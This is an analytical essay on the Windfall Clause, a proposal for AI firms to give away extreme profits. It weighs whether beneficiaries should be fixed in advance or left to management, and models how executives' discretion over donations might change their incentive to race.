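# Fixing the beneficiaries of AI windfall profits in advance or leaving the choice to management

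## Extreme AI profits and the promise to give part of them away

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), a Windfall Clause is a binding promise by a company to give away part of its profits if they ever grow to a noticeable share of the world's economic output. If AI comes to do most of the work that people are now paid to do, the few firms that own it could earn more than any company has before, while many people lose their income. A firm that signs a Windfall Clause early gives up very little, because it will probably never owe anything. But if the profits do come, the gift could be hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The promise can name the recipients, or the firm's managers can choose them later.

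### From a principle to a contract

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the idea in 2014, near the end of *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than people. His "common good principle" held that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He proposed that it start as a voluntary moral norm, which states might later write into laws and treaties.

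Bostrom thought a firm could satisfy the principle and still operate as an ordinary business by adopting a "windfall clause". Shareholders would keep all profits up to some very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and everything above it would go to humanity, either evenly or according to universal moral criteria. Since hardly any firm expects to reach such a ceiling, adopting the clause should cost almost nothing. Unlike an even split, universal moral criteria would need someone to interpret them, and Bostrom did not say in this remark who that would be.

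A group at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, designed a contract based on the remark. O'Keefe, who led the project, presented it in a 2019 talk as work to advance Bostrom's principle. In the full proposal, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked out how much a firm would owe, why it might agree and whether American corporate law would let it. They wrote that they were "not very confident" that firms ought to adopt the Clause, all things considered.

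Their terms are still in use. Windfall profits are annual profits equal to a noticeable share of world output, roughly 1% or more. In the talk, O'Keefe described them as gains that no AI developer could expect without a fundamental breakthrough. A firm that agrees to the Clause is a signatory. It pays the money to a distributor, which passes it on or spends it. The beneficiary is the person, group or cause that the money is ultimately for. If a signatory paid into a health fund and the fund bought mosquito nets, the fund would be the distributor and the families who used the nets would be the beneficiaries. A contract can specify the distributor in great detail but leave the beneficiary almost entirely undefined.

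### Why anyone would want such a promise

The first motive O'Keefe and colleagues give is unemployment. Earlier machines eliminated particular jobs, but new kinds of work eventually appeared. A technology that can replace human labour at nearly every task might leave people no new work to move into, making them unemployable through no fault of their own. Poor countries could also lose the route to wealth that cheap factory labour once offered. A real chance of these outcomes is enough to support the argument, because a signatory pays only if the windfall arrives.

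Concentration of wealth would be a worry even if jobs survived. AI may favour a handful of very large firms, since having more data and greater scale helps a firm gain still more of both, and the gains would then flow to those firms' shareholders. Spreading the gains more widely would do more good, because an extra dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one. Great fortunes also buy political influence, which could last a long time if the leading firm keeps its position.

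O'Keefe and colleagues argue that people bargain better over how to divide wealth before anyone has it, which bears directly on when to choose the beneficiaries. Once some people are far richer and others resent it, the discussion turns into a fight. A Clause signed early would give people something concrete to agree on, and it would give workers a kind of insurance against losing their livelihoods.

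A government could pursue the same aims with a tax, and O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively recommend that a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax replace the Clause if one is ever adopted. They argue for a private contract because such a tax seems politically infeasible. National taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the taxing country, and the countries that host the winning firms will probably be rich already. A legislature that waits for the windfall before acting would also face the lobbyists of the wealthiest company in history.

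### The schedule of payments

How much a signatory owes depends on its pre-tax profits as a share of world output that year. As with income tax brackets, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the rates as an illustration and expect better ones to replace them. The dollar figures below use the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 projection of world output in 2026, $123.6 trillion, as given in Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*.

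| Annual profits as a share of world output | The same range in 2026 dollars | Share owed on profits within the range |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $124 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $124 billion to $1.24 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.24 trillion to $12.4 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.4 trillion | 50% |

A signatory whose profits equal 2% of world output owes nothing on the first 0.1%. It owes one hundredth of the next 0.9%, which is 0.009% of world output, and a fifth of the remaining 1%, which is 0.2%. The total gift is 0.209% of world output, or about a tenth of the firm's profits. In 2026 dollars, that is roughly $258 billion out of $2.5 trillion.

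The average rate climbs slowly. A firm at the 1% mark gives away 0.9% of its profits, and a firm at the 10% mark about 18%. An extra dollar of profit never leaves the signatory poorer, so it has no reason to hold its earnings down. Bostrom's harsher version gave humanity everything above the ceiling, so the firm had nothing to gain from earning more. Tying the brackets to world output also accounts for economic growth, since a sum that looks colossal now might be unremarkable in an economy several times larger.

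The 1% bracket raises little money, but it gets the signatory used to paying long before the large payments fall due and makes it harder for the signatory to deny later that it meant the promise. It also requires someone to set up a distributor while the stakes are low, when the parties are more likely to argue about the distributor's merits than about their own shares.

### Why a firm might sign

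The Clause is voluntary, so firms need a reason to sign it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a signatory to gain goodwill among customers and an advantage in hiring. They also expect some protection against hostile governments, which may hesitate to seize a company that has promised to share its profits. They cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than firms with a poor one. A promise that may never cost a firm anything is weaker evidence of social responsibility than a record of good conduct, so a signatory would probably save much less on wages.

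*The Windfall Clause* also argues that the promise is cheap for a firm to make. It supposes that a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, in 2010 dollars, in a world economy of $268 trillion. Under the schedule, the firm would then owe about $488 billion a year. The paper treats these payments as continuing forever, discounts them back to 2019 at 10% a year, and multiplies the result by the 1% chance. The expected cost is $649 million, about 60% more than the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave away that year. This calculation reduces each payment by a tenth for every year of delay. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for every year, gives about $1.1 billion, which is also small compared with the possible profits.

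The result depends heavily on the assumed 1% chance of a windfall, though. A firm with a 10% chance faces ten times the expected cost, and a firm that is almost certain of a windfall faces nearly the full cost. O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive because a firm becomes less likely to sign as its prospects improve. In 2019, O'Keefe could report only informal conversations with companies, which had gone fairly well.

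### Where present profits stand

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only one company had made enough profit to reach even the second bracket. Saudi Aramco, the state oil producer, made $111 billion in 2018, or 0.129% of that year's world output. Apple, the most profitable technology company, had made about $60 billion and would have owed nothing. The researchers found no firm in history whose profits had reached 1% of world output.

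The gap has since narrowed. NVIDIA, which designs the chips that run much of the world's AI, is now one of the most profitable technology companies. It reported income before tax of $141.5 billion for the year to January 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). That exceeds the threshold of 0.1% of world output, even using the larger output projected for 2026. Under the schedule, NVIDIA would have had to give away about $180 million.

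Profits then grew quickly. NVIDIA earned $58.3 billion and $59.7 billion after tax in the next two quarters, and in November 2026 it reported $65.3 billion for the quarter to October, about twice the figure of a year before. Including the quarter that ended in January, it earned roughly $226 billion after tax in twelve months. But the schedule counts profits before tax. At the tax rate of 17% to 19% that NVIDIA expected for its current financial year, the pre-tax figure is about $270 billion, or 0.22% of world output. That is a little over a fifth of the windfall mark, which NVIDIA would reach if its profits doubled two or three more times.

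If NVIDIA had signed, it would owe about $1.5 billion for those twelve months, or roughly half a percent of its pre-tax profits. That is a smaller share than the roughly 1% of pre-tax earnings that a typical large American company already gives to charity. The steep rates begin only when profits reach $1.24 trillion.

AI developers can be much further from windfall profits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune (November 2026) described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* A firm without profits owes nothing at any rate in the table. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Clause with a different firm in mind, one that earns the windfall by building or using a capable AI system. NVIDIA earns its money overwhelmingly by selling hardware to such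 firms, and data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue in the latest quarter. If the profits stay with suppliers, a Clause signed only by AI developers would collect very little. Nobody can yet tell which firms will end up with the profits, which is one reason to ask for promises in advance.

### What the proposal left open

On how much to give, O'Keefe and colleagues were precise. On whom to give it to, they offered four aims and no final beneficiary.

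Their first aim is effectiveness, which could mean doing the most good per dollar or, more narrowly, repairing the harm that AI has done to workers. Even a worldwide scheme would have to choose between equal shares for every country, equal shares for every person, and larger or faster payments to the poor. Accountability means keeping the people who spend the money from favouring their own causes or social circles, for instance by requiring them to publish their reasons or submit to outside review. Legitimacy rests on the idea that if the money is for everyone, everyone should have some say in its use, whether through elections, international organisations or a right to sue. The last aim is firm buy-in, since companies will sign only terms they find acceptable. One way to win them over is to allow them "some influence over how the windfall is spent".

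O'Keefe and colleagues admit that these aims can conflict, and the last is especially hard to reconcile with accountability. They wanted a Clause partly to limit powerful actors' influence over where the windfall goes, and the signatory would be among the most powerful actors in the world. How much influence counts as "some" remains unsettled. An appendix sketches three possible distributors, but signatories may use any of them, combine them or devise something else.

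O'Keefe and colleagues have a respectable reason for leaving the choice of beneficiaries open: they want to be free to send the money wherever it will do the most good when it arrives. They therefore reject spending all of it on a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody, and point to estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than cash. But they also argue that people divide wealth more sensibly before anyone holds it. If so, it is strange to put off choosing the beneficiaries, which is surely the most contested part of the division.

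In one of their historical precedents, management chose the sum and the recipient after the profits had come in. The mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made enormous profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb, and came to see them as a political liability. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare in the colony, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down for fear of drawing attention to how much the company had earned.

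In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, the forum writer Larks (2023) objected that a Windfall Clause without named beneficiaries would in practice let the winning firm's chief executive direct the money, making it even more attractive to win the race to advanced AI. Larks suggested that firms fix the beneficiaries in advance rather than leave them to "the subsequent discretion of management".

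## What can be fixed in advance and what can be left open

A firm that signs a Windfall Clause faces several choices about who receives the money, and it can settle some of them when it signs and postpone the rest. How much it will owe is a separate matter. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe compared the scheme to a funnel. The payment schedule at the top determines how much money goes in, and the bottom is whatever people then do with it.

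### Five separate choices

Someone has to choose the beneficiaries, their shares, the purpose of the payments, who decides anything left open, and who may change the terms later. A contract can be strict about some of these choices and vague about others.

How the money is divided can matter as much as who is entitled to it. Suppose a firm has promised money to all of humanity and owes $258 billion a year, as it would in 2026 if its profits were 2% of world output. An equal split among roughly eight billion people would give each person about $32. An equal split among the 193 member states of the United Nations (UN) would give each country $1.3 billion, which is more than $100,000 per inhabitant of Tuvalu and less than a dollar per inhabitant of India. O’Keefe and colleagues raised equal shares for every country as a possibility, an idea Larks called absurd.

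A purpose limits what the money can be spent on without naming who will benefit. A promise to benefit humanity would allow both a malaria programme and retraining for workers who lost their jobs to AI, though the two would reach almost entirely different people.

Settling the recipients and their shares in advance still leaves open who runs the scheme. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares plans for sharing income in an economy where machines do most of the work. With a universal basic income, the government sends everyone cash, and citizens influence the businesses behind the money only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares in those businesses and can pass on the dividends. With "universal basic capital", each person owns shares directly. All three could pay the same sum to the same people,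 but different people would control the underlying wealth. Trammell and Ho rank philanthropic giving lowest for recipients' control, since it gives them none.

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) likewise treats sharing AI's profits and sharing its governance as different goals. Everyone could receive a cheque, for example, without having any say in its size or in whether another follows. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe worked on both this paper and the earlier 2020 proposal.

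How secure a beneficiary's payment is depends partly on who can amend the rules. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* compares two American schemes that pay every member of a group. Alaska sends each resident a yearly dividend from its oil revenue, typically between $1,000 and $2,000. An ordinary statute provides for the dividend, and the state can cut or suspend payments in a budget crisis. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from a fund of casino revenue, and holds children's shares in trust until they grow up. Tribal law protects the members' entitlement. Both schemes settle who benefits, but an Alaskan's dividend depends much more than a Cherokee member's payment on what the legislature does next year.

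The 2020 proposal has its own amendment power. O'Keefe and colleagues doubted that anyone could define in advance a global tax good enough to replace the Clause, so they suggested letting a signatory petition an independent international body, which would judge whether a particular tax should replace all or part of the signatory's obligation. That body could end the payments to any beneficiary, even one named in the contract.

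### What counts as fixed

A fixed beneficiary is one that somebody has named, or defined by a formula, before anyone knows which firm will earn the windfall. Formulas are needed for groups whose members nobody can list yet, such as everyone alive in 2045. "Every living adult, in equal shares" is fixed even though the group changes every day, because applying it takes counting and very little judgement. "The most effective charities" is not fixed, since two honest people could choose different charities from the same evidence. A promise to pay whichever charity a particular evaluator ranks first is a borderline case, because it is worded as a formula but leaves the choice to the evaluator.

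The definition depends on the date because people choose differently when they do not know how a choice will affect them. In the podcast, O'Keefe applied this idea, familiar from the philosopher John Rawls, to the industrial revolution. People who did not know whether they would live in a country that industrialised early or late would probably have wanted a more equal division of the gains. In practice, people learn gradually how a choice will affect them. A firm that is well ahead of its rivals already has a fair idea that the money it is giving away will be its own, so a choice made at that point is only partly made in advance.

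Management discretion is the power of the winning firm's executives to choose the beneficiaries after the profits arrive, either directly or by designing the distributor. A chief executive who names a favourite museum when signing the Clause has fixed the beneficiary in advance, even if the choice is self-serving. If a panel of independent experts picks the grants after the windfall, the panel has discretion but management does not. So the two options do not cover everything a firm could do, and many of the proposals lie between them.

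Each firm could also fix a different beneficiary. That would satisfy the definition, but Larks's hope that fixed beneficiaries would make firms race less depends on all of them choosing the same one.

Fixing the purpose of the money can look like fixing the beneficiary, but it leaves the recipients open. A promise to spend the money on "ending extreme poverty" rules out funding opera houses, but someone must still choose between countries, between cash and clinics, and between people who are poor now and people who may be poor later. Whoever makes those choices, whether the winning firm's executives or an outside body, has discretion within the limits of the purpose.

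A firm can also choose in advance the institution that will receive the money and let its trustees decide how to use it. OpenAI had such an arrangement in 2020, which O'Keefe, who worked there, described as similar in many ways to the Windfall Clause. Investors' returns were capped, and profits above the cap would go to the OpenAI non-profit, which had to use them for charitable purposes. Anyone could see years ahead which organisation would get the money, but not which people would benefit. Much therefore depends on who appoints the trustees and who can dismiss them.

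Firms, too, may care which of these arrangements is used. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) expect a firm to view donations restricted to highly effective causes differently from donations over which all competitors have an equal say.

### Three sketches of a distributor

O'Keefe and colleagues stress that each of their three possible distributors is a "mere sketch", and some of the details are only suggestions.

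| Choice | Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund | Windfall Trust | AI for Good Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Open | Fixed: every living person, or perhaps every adult | Open |
| In what shares | Open, with possible limits by country | Fixed: equal | Open |
| For what purpose | Fixed: raising global welfare | Fixed: the financial benefit of the beneficiaries | Fixed: using AI for the UN's development goals |
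| Who decides the rest | Expert grant-makers | Trustees | An oversight body and its specialised units |
| Who may amend the terms | Open | Open | Mostly open; the oversight body may accept similar goals |

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund has a fixed purpose but leaves the recipients open. Its managers would be experts in fields such as public health, economics and psychology, and they would fund only highly cost-effective projects. The purpose is extremely broad, and O'Keefe and colleagues do not settle whether it includes the welfare of animals and future generations.

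O'Keefe and colleagues do consider fixing some of the shares. The cheapest ways of helping people are concentrated in the poorest countries, and people elsewhere might resent getting nothing. The Clause could therefore guarantee that projects in every country receive a set amount each year, possibly in proportion to population. The managers would still choose the projects but could not leave out any country. This would make the spending somewhat less effective, but they suggest it to gain political acceptance.

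Only the Windfall Trust has a fixed beneficiary. The signatory would pay automatically into a trust, a legal arrangement in which trustees manage property for other people, and every person in the world would be an equal beneficiary. A trust with eight billion beneficiaries would be hard to manage, so O'Keefe suggested in the podcast that there might be one for every 100,000 people. That would mean about 80,000 trusts. The founders could also give beneficiaries an equal say in running the trusts.

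The trustees would still have to decide whether to pay the money out or invest it for people who will be alive later, and a family in need now might disagree strongly with their choice. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that, to make the Clause more attractive to firms, the Trust could offer to buy the signatory or its assets at a "lucrative" price, perhaps with the consent of a majority of living beneficiaries. Part of the donated money would then go back to the firm's investors. Humanity would own the firm or its assets in return, but if the Trust paid too much, the shareholders would also benefit from the donation.

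The proposal did not last, but the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had helped O'Keefe develop the sketch, began a project under the same name to design a fund in which everyone born on earth would have a share. Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, proposes starting payments with the poorest communities and extending them to others as the money grows. Everyone would still benefit in the long run, but shares would start out unequal, and somebody would have to decide which communities are the poorest and when to extend payments to others.

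The AI for Good Fund would work towards the Sustainable Development Goals, which the UN's member states have agreed on and which include ending poverty and hunger. An oversight body would divide the money among specialised "pods" for areas such as health, the environment and infrastructure, and could create, merge, split and close pods. Each pod would have broad freedom to hire researchers, collect data and pay for computing power, as long as its work used AI or dealt with its effects. One pod might pay workers displaced by automation to study or help in their communities.

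AI firms have a larger role in this sketch than in the others. They might hold seats on the oversight body, alongside governments, development experts and elected representatives. The units might also need the signatory's AI systems, and O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the firm could donate such services and deduct them from what it owes, if a unit has asked for them. The firm's executives would then help oversee the spending, and the firm would supply some of the services. This would give the executives influence, but not management discretion as long as the other members of the body could outvote them.

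### Candidates for a fixed beneficiary

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* lists eleven possible beneficiaries, none of which Larks thought ideal. Two are jokes: King Charles II, for his family's long experience of holding great power without using it, and Larks personally. The others are at least workable in principle, but the list is brief and some of their drawbacks need more explanation.

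Some of the money could go to investors. A firm might create a special class of shares whose owners have no vote and no legal right to profits, and then pay the windfall to them. Executives' pay would not depend on these payments. But the firm would remain an ordinary company in most respects, and its extraordinary profits would go to people who could afford to buy its shares. The money could also go to the investors in all the firms developing advanced AI. This would reduce the harm of losing, because the loser's investors would share in the winner's profits, but Larks thought it would probably violate antitrust law.

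Other candidates are defined by what people own. If the signatory bought bitcoin with the windfall, the price would rise and everyone who already held bitcoin would gain. This is easy to do, and anyone can join this group by buying some, but bitcoin consumes a lot of electricity. The signatory could also put the money in a bank account and never touch it. Ignoring complications from financial regulation, this would slightly reduce inflation, so everyone else's dollars would buy a little more. Or it could invest in the world stock market and never sell, which would subsidise economic growth everywhere and make existing shareholders richer.

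These options have the advantage of needing no distributor. The benefit arrives through market prices, so nobody has to find the recipients, check their identity or judge what they deserve. But the people who own the most also gain the most, and a person without savings gets nothing directly. This fits poorly with a Clause meant partly to help people who have lost their income.

Equal payments to every person avoid this problem. Larks pointed to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people, as a model, but warned that reaching everyone could be hard. The list requires that people receive cash, not services that somebody buys "on behalf of" them. This condition follows from the definition of a fixed beneficiary, because anyone who spends the money for humanity's benefit is again choosing which people gain and how. It does not show that cash is the best use of the money.

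Paying all Americans equally would be easier, since the US already has systems for sending money to its residents. But limiting the payments to Americans is somewhat arbitrary, because a Canadian who lost a job to the same AI system would get nothing. Yelizarova notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a similar plan in 2021, in which large companies would contribute shares to a public fund that would make yearly payments to every US citizen.

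Larks also listed the US government and the UN. Larks saw the US government as relatively benevolent by historical standards, and paying it would give the world's most powerful state an interest in the scheme. The UN represents most people in the world, at least in theory. Larks considered both quite wasteful, and the problem of the arbitrary line also applies to the US government.

Strictly speaking, though, neither of them is a fixed beneficiary, because both are institutions whose trustees are free to choose how the money is used. A government that received a trillion dollars could cut taxes, build hospitals or buy weapons, and the contract would not determine who was better off. Naming a government does achieve Larks's main aim of taking the choice away from the winning firm's executives, but it gives that choice to politicians.

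### Would managers really control the money?

All of this matters more if the original proposal gives managers control of the money, and Larks thought that in practice it would. A chief executive who could previously spend perhaps a few percent of the profits freely might direct about half of them. The money could not be spent on personal luxuries, but very rich people often have political causes, and an account restricted to "philanthropy" might be almost as useful to them as their own wealth. Larks considered "the benefit of all humanity" too subjective to restrain anyone and doubted that humanity could sue.

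The top rate in the illustrative schedule is one half and the average rate is much lower, but the sum could still be hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

Ben West, a commenter on the forum, objected that it is wrong to describe the chief executive as controlling the spending, because, as West read the appendix, every sketch sends the money to a trust that the developer does not control. West acknowledged a possible reply, that the firm could set up a trust to buy yachts for its chief executive. Larks narrowed the criticism in a reply on 11 March 2023, saying it was aimed at how attempts to implement the Clause looked at the time. Larks knew of no firm that had signed a Clause and created a binding trust to go with it, and expected that the managers of any firm planning such a trust would have "a huge amount of discretion about its makeup".

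West also asked whether shareholders could direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. Larks agreed that this would weaken the chief executive's incentive to race, but thought the Clause would then have little effect. A shareholder who already gives to charity could count the firm's donation towards their usual amount, give less from other income, and be as well off as without the Clause.

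West is right about the sketches. O'Keefe and colleagues define the distributor as the signatory's counterparty in the contract, and they "hold firmly" that decisions about who benefits should not stay in private hands. But nothing obliges a signatory to use their sketches, and they expected negotiations over the distributor's design to continue after the Clause was in place. O'Keefe called firms "key stakeholders" in that design. Three years later, Seger and colleagues described the distributor just as loosely, as a body that might fund charities, build infrastructure or pass money to governments.

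In their sketches of the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund and the Windfall Trust, O'Keefe and colleagues also do not specify who appoints the first managers or trustees, which leaves both proposals open to Larks's reply. If executives make the appointments once, long before the windfall, they influence what sort of people will spend the money but cannot steer the grants afterwards. If executives make the appointments when the profits are already arriving, or can replace trustees who displease them, management still has discretion over the money even though someone else holds it. The small payments due before the windfall would require someone to create a distributor early, but they would not stop executives from appointing their friends to run it.

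## Whether management discretion makes winning the race more attractive

If the winning firm's executives end up choosing where the donated money goes, the promise to donate it may change how hard they try to win. Supporters of the Windfall Clause hoped it would make competition less intense. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that sharing the money internationally could make countries less adversarial in pursuing the benefits of AI. Similar reasoning applies to firms, since a clause reduces the winner's gains and may benefit the runner-up.

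Larks argued in 2023 that a windfall clause would speed up the AI race rather than slow it if managers controlled the donations. A firm in a greater hurry spends less time checking that its system is safe, and Larks's main fear was that an unsafe system could kill everyone. Larks would have accepted a few people becoming trillionaires if that meant a slower race, so the case against the clause depends mostly on whether it speeds the race up.

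### The argument step by step

Larks starts with an ordinary company, where managers have wide freedom over strategy, prices and hiring, but the profits belong to the shareholders, and the board supervises dividends, share buybacks and large acquisitions. A big technology firm has many shareholders, since almost anyone with an index fund, which buys a little of every large company, owns some of Google and Microsoft. Even a private start-up usually has venture capital investors, who may be investing for pension funds and insurers. Without a clause, a chief executive who wins the race therefore keeps only a small part of the profits. Larks suggests perhaps 10% for a founder who needed little outside capital and much less for a hired executive.

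With a clause, Larks expects the winning firm's managers to direct the donated part and to value that power nearly as much as owning the money. A defeated chief executive with savings in the stock market would otherwise get a small share of the winner's profits. The clause shrinks that share, and a rival spends the difference on causes the loser may detest. Larks therefore guesses that the clause makes finishing first more attractive and finishing second less so, despite thinking that billionaires' charitable giving does a lot of good.

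### When the prize grows

Ben West illustrated the argument with numbers in a comment, which Larks called a good summary. In West's example, a founder owns 10% of the winning company and, without a clause, can spend 10% of the profits on anything. If a clause requires half of the profits to be donated, the founder gets 5% of the profits (10% of the remaining half) and also chooses which charities receive the donated 50%. West suggested that a chief executive might prefer this to keeping 10%.

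To generalise the example, let *a* be the share of the company that the executive owns and *t* the share of profits that the clause donates. Let *v* be the value the executive places on directing a donated dollar, relative to owning one. If *v* is 0.5, the executive values directing a dollar as much as owning fifty cents.

Without a clause, each dollar of profit is worth *a* to the executive. With a clause, it is worth

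(1 − *t*)*a* + *tv*.

The first term is the executive's share of what remains for shareholders, and the second is the value of directing the donations. Subtracting *a* gives the change in the prize, *t*(*v* − *a*), so the prize grows whenever *v* is greater than *a*. For every dollar the clause moves to donations, the executive loses *a* as an owner and gains *v* as a donor. The size of the donation affects only how much the prize changes, not whether it rises or falls.

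West's founder breaks even when *v* is 0.1. When *v* is 0.5, the founder's prize triples, from 10% of the profits to the equivalent of 30%. A hired executive with 0.5% of the shares has almost nothing to lose, and at the same *v* the prize rises about fiftyfold, from 0.5% to just over 25%.

Donating half is an extreme case, though. Under the 2020 schedule, a firm whose profits equal 2% of world output gives away only about a tenth of them. The founder's prize then rises from 10% to about 14%. The hired executive's rises from 0.5% to about 5.7%, which is still a large change for someone with few shares.

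*v* can hardly exceed 1, because anyone who owns a dollar can give it away. Tax might raise it slightly above 1, since a firm can deduct some donations from its taxable profits, while an executive pays tax on dividends before donating them.

### How much executives own

Company filings and press reports from 2026 give a fairly good idea of *a*. Anthropic filed in October to go public, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculated that each co-founder, including chief executive Dario Amodei, owned about 1.4% of the company. Together the seven owned roughly 10%, which matches Larks's figure for a single founder. Larks had assumed a firm that needed little outside capital, whereas AI developers need an enormous amount. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reported that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November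 share offering and a concurrent private sale.

Sam Altman of OpenAI owns even less, with no direct stake in the company and only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). At the other extreme, Elon Musk holds 48.4% of SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, although some of his shares are subject to vesting conditions (Chowdhury, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO*).

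In the table's hypothetical case, each firm has promised to donate half of its profits, and its chief executive directs all the donations. The prizes are percentages of the firm's profits.

| Chief executive | Prize without a clause | Prize with a clause if *v* is 0.1 | Prize with a clause if *v* is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | About 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Hired executive with 0.5% | 0.5 | 5.3 | 25.3 |
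| Amodei | 1.4 | 5.7 | 25.7 |
| West's founder with 10% | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Musk | 48.4 | 29.2 | 49.2 |

Larks's assumption that most profits go to other people is right for Anthropic and OpenAI but doubtful for SpaceX. Musk would have to value directing a dollar at more than 48 cents before a discretionary clause made winning more attractive to him, and at 50 cents the difference would be trivial. Altman would need to value directing it only slightly. A chief executive without shares loses no money under such a clause, though people might take the lack of shares as a sign of disinterest.

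But executives probably already get more from profits than their ownership stakes suggest. Companies reinvest much of what they earn, and a chief executive who decides which data centres to build has power over money that belongs to the shareholders. A clause would take some of that money away. An executive who values this power will gain from the clause only if *v* exceeds *a* by enough to make up for the loss. Larks acknowledges that executives have more freedom over capital spending than over dividends, but points out that the board expects the investments to make a profit.

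### What executives say they want

Estimating *v* is much harder. Dina describes a September 2026 interview with *Vanity Fair* in which Altman gave some indication of it. He said money used to motivate him strongly but there was no more "stuff" he wanted. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he answered that this "would be closer to true". He also said he wanted to do the most interesting and impactful job in the world and to leave a mark.

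Someone with those motives would value an extra dollar mainly for what it can change in the world, and directing a donated dollar could do much the same. This supports Larks, but Altman was explaining why he does his job and had not been asked how he would feel about directing a charity budget.

Amodei's donations are more direct evidence. Lichtenberg reports that he has put 4.6 million Anthropic shares into donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund owns whatever the donor gives it, and the donor recommends which charities should receive the money. The shares were worth about $270 million at the price of Anthropic's last private funding round. Amodei gave up owning that money in return for advising on its use, which suggests that his *v* was close to 1 for that amount, after allowing for any tax relief. But the shares were less than 2% of his holding, and he might care much less about directing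 the hundredth billion dollars than the first.

All seven co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, which strengthens Larks's argument. If an executive would have donated a dollar anyway, it makes little difference whether the executive or the company owns it first. A *v* of 1 would raise Amodei's prize from 1.4% of the profits to almost 51%, so the most generous executives would gain the most from management discretion. Whether this makes them race depends on how they feel about a rival giving the money away instead.

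Some executives' public statements suggest the opposite. When OpenAI announced that it had filed to go public, Altman argued in an accompanying post that AI should be broadly distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). An executive who believes this might not want a huge discretionary fund, but the same belief is also a good reason to keep such a fund out of a competitor's hands. I would not put much weight on the statement in either direction, because a company about to sell shares has good reason to sound public-spirited.

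An executive might also expect so much power from winning that the donations hardly matter. Larks's comparison covers only what executives get from the profits, and on that measure the clause triples the prize. But suppose West's founder values everything else about winning, such as fame and control over the technology, as highly as owning all of the profits. The clause then raises the total prize from the equivalent of 110% of the profits to 130%, an increase of less than a fifth.

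Such a person might also have little use for a grant budget, which would make *v* small. For an executive with almost no shares, even a small *v* is greater than *a*, but the gain would probably be too small to affect how fast the firm moves. The objection is therefore a strong reason to think Larks's effect is small, but a much weaker reason to doubt its direction.

### How much influence is enough

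The figures so far are based on the assumption that the chief executive controls every donated dollar. West objects that an independent trust would control the money, and Larks replies that managers would design the trust. Their disagreement is about how much influence executives would keep. If executives have a fraction *d* of the influence over the donations, a dollar of donations is worth *dv* to them, and the prize grows only when *dv* is greater than *a*.

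If *v* is 0.5, West's founder needs more than 20% of the influence to gain from the clause. The hired executive would need more than 1%, Amodei just under 3%, and Musk almost all of it. An independent distributor can therefore remove most of the extra prize, though executives who own few shares may still gain a little. That gain may be too small to worry about. For example, if the hired executive has 5% of the influence over a donation of half the profits, the prize is worth 1.5% of the profits, compared with 0.5% without a clause and 25.3% with complete control.

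A commenter asked Larks whether putting the donations under the board's oversight would help, and Larks thought it would not help much. If shareholders paid close attention, they might elect directors partly for their views on charity, and political parties might even nominate candidates. Shareholders would then be directing the donations collectively. If they paid only the usual amount of attention, the board would probably stop the chief executive from buying yachts or funding terrorists but would not interfere in a choice between an opera house and a civil liberties group. Larks added that boards are weak at many technology start-ups, where founders hold extra votes or the directors are their friends.

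Larks's objection applies only partly to Anthropic's board. The co-founders' company has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of the seven directors. Zinner reports that a separate trust elects the other four, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested. So the founders cannot choose most of the board themselves. But the rest of the objection still applies, because independent directors might also defer to the chief executive on which good cause to support.

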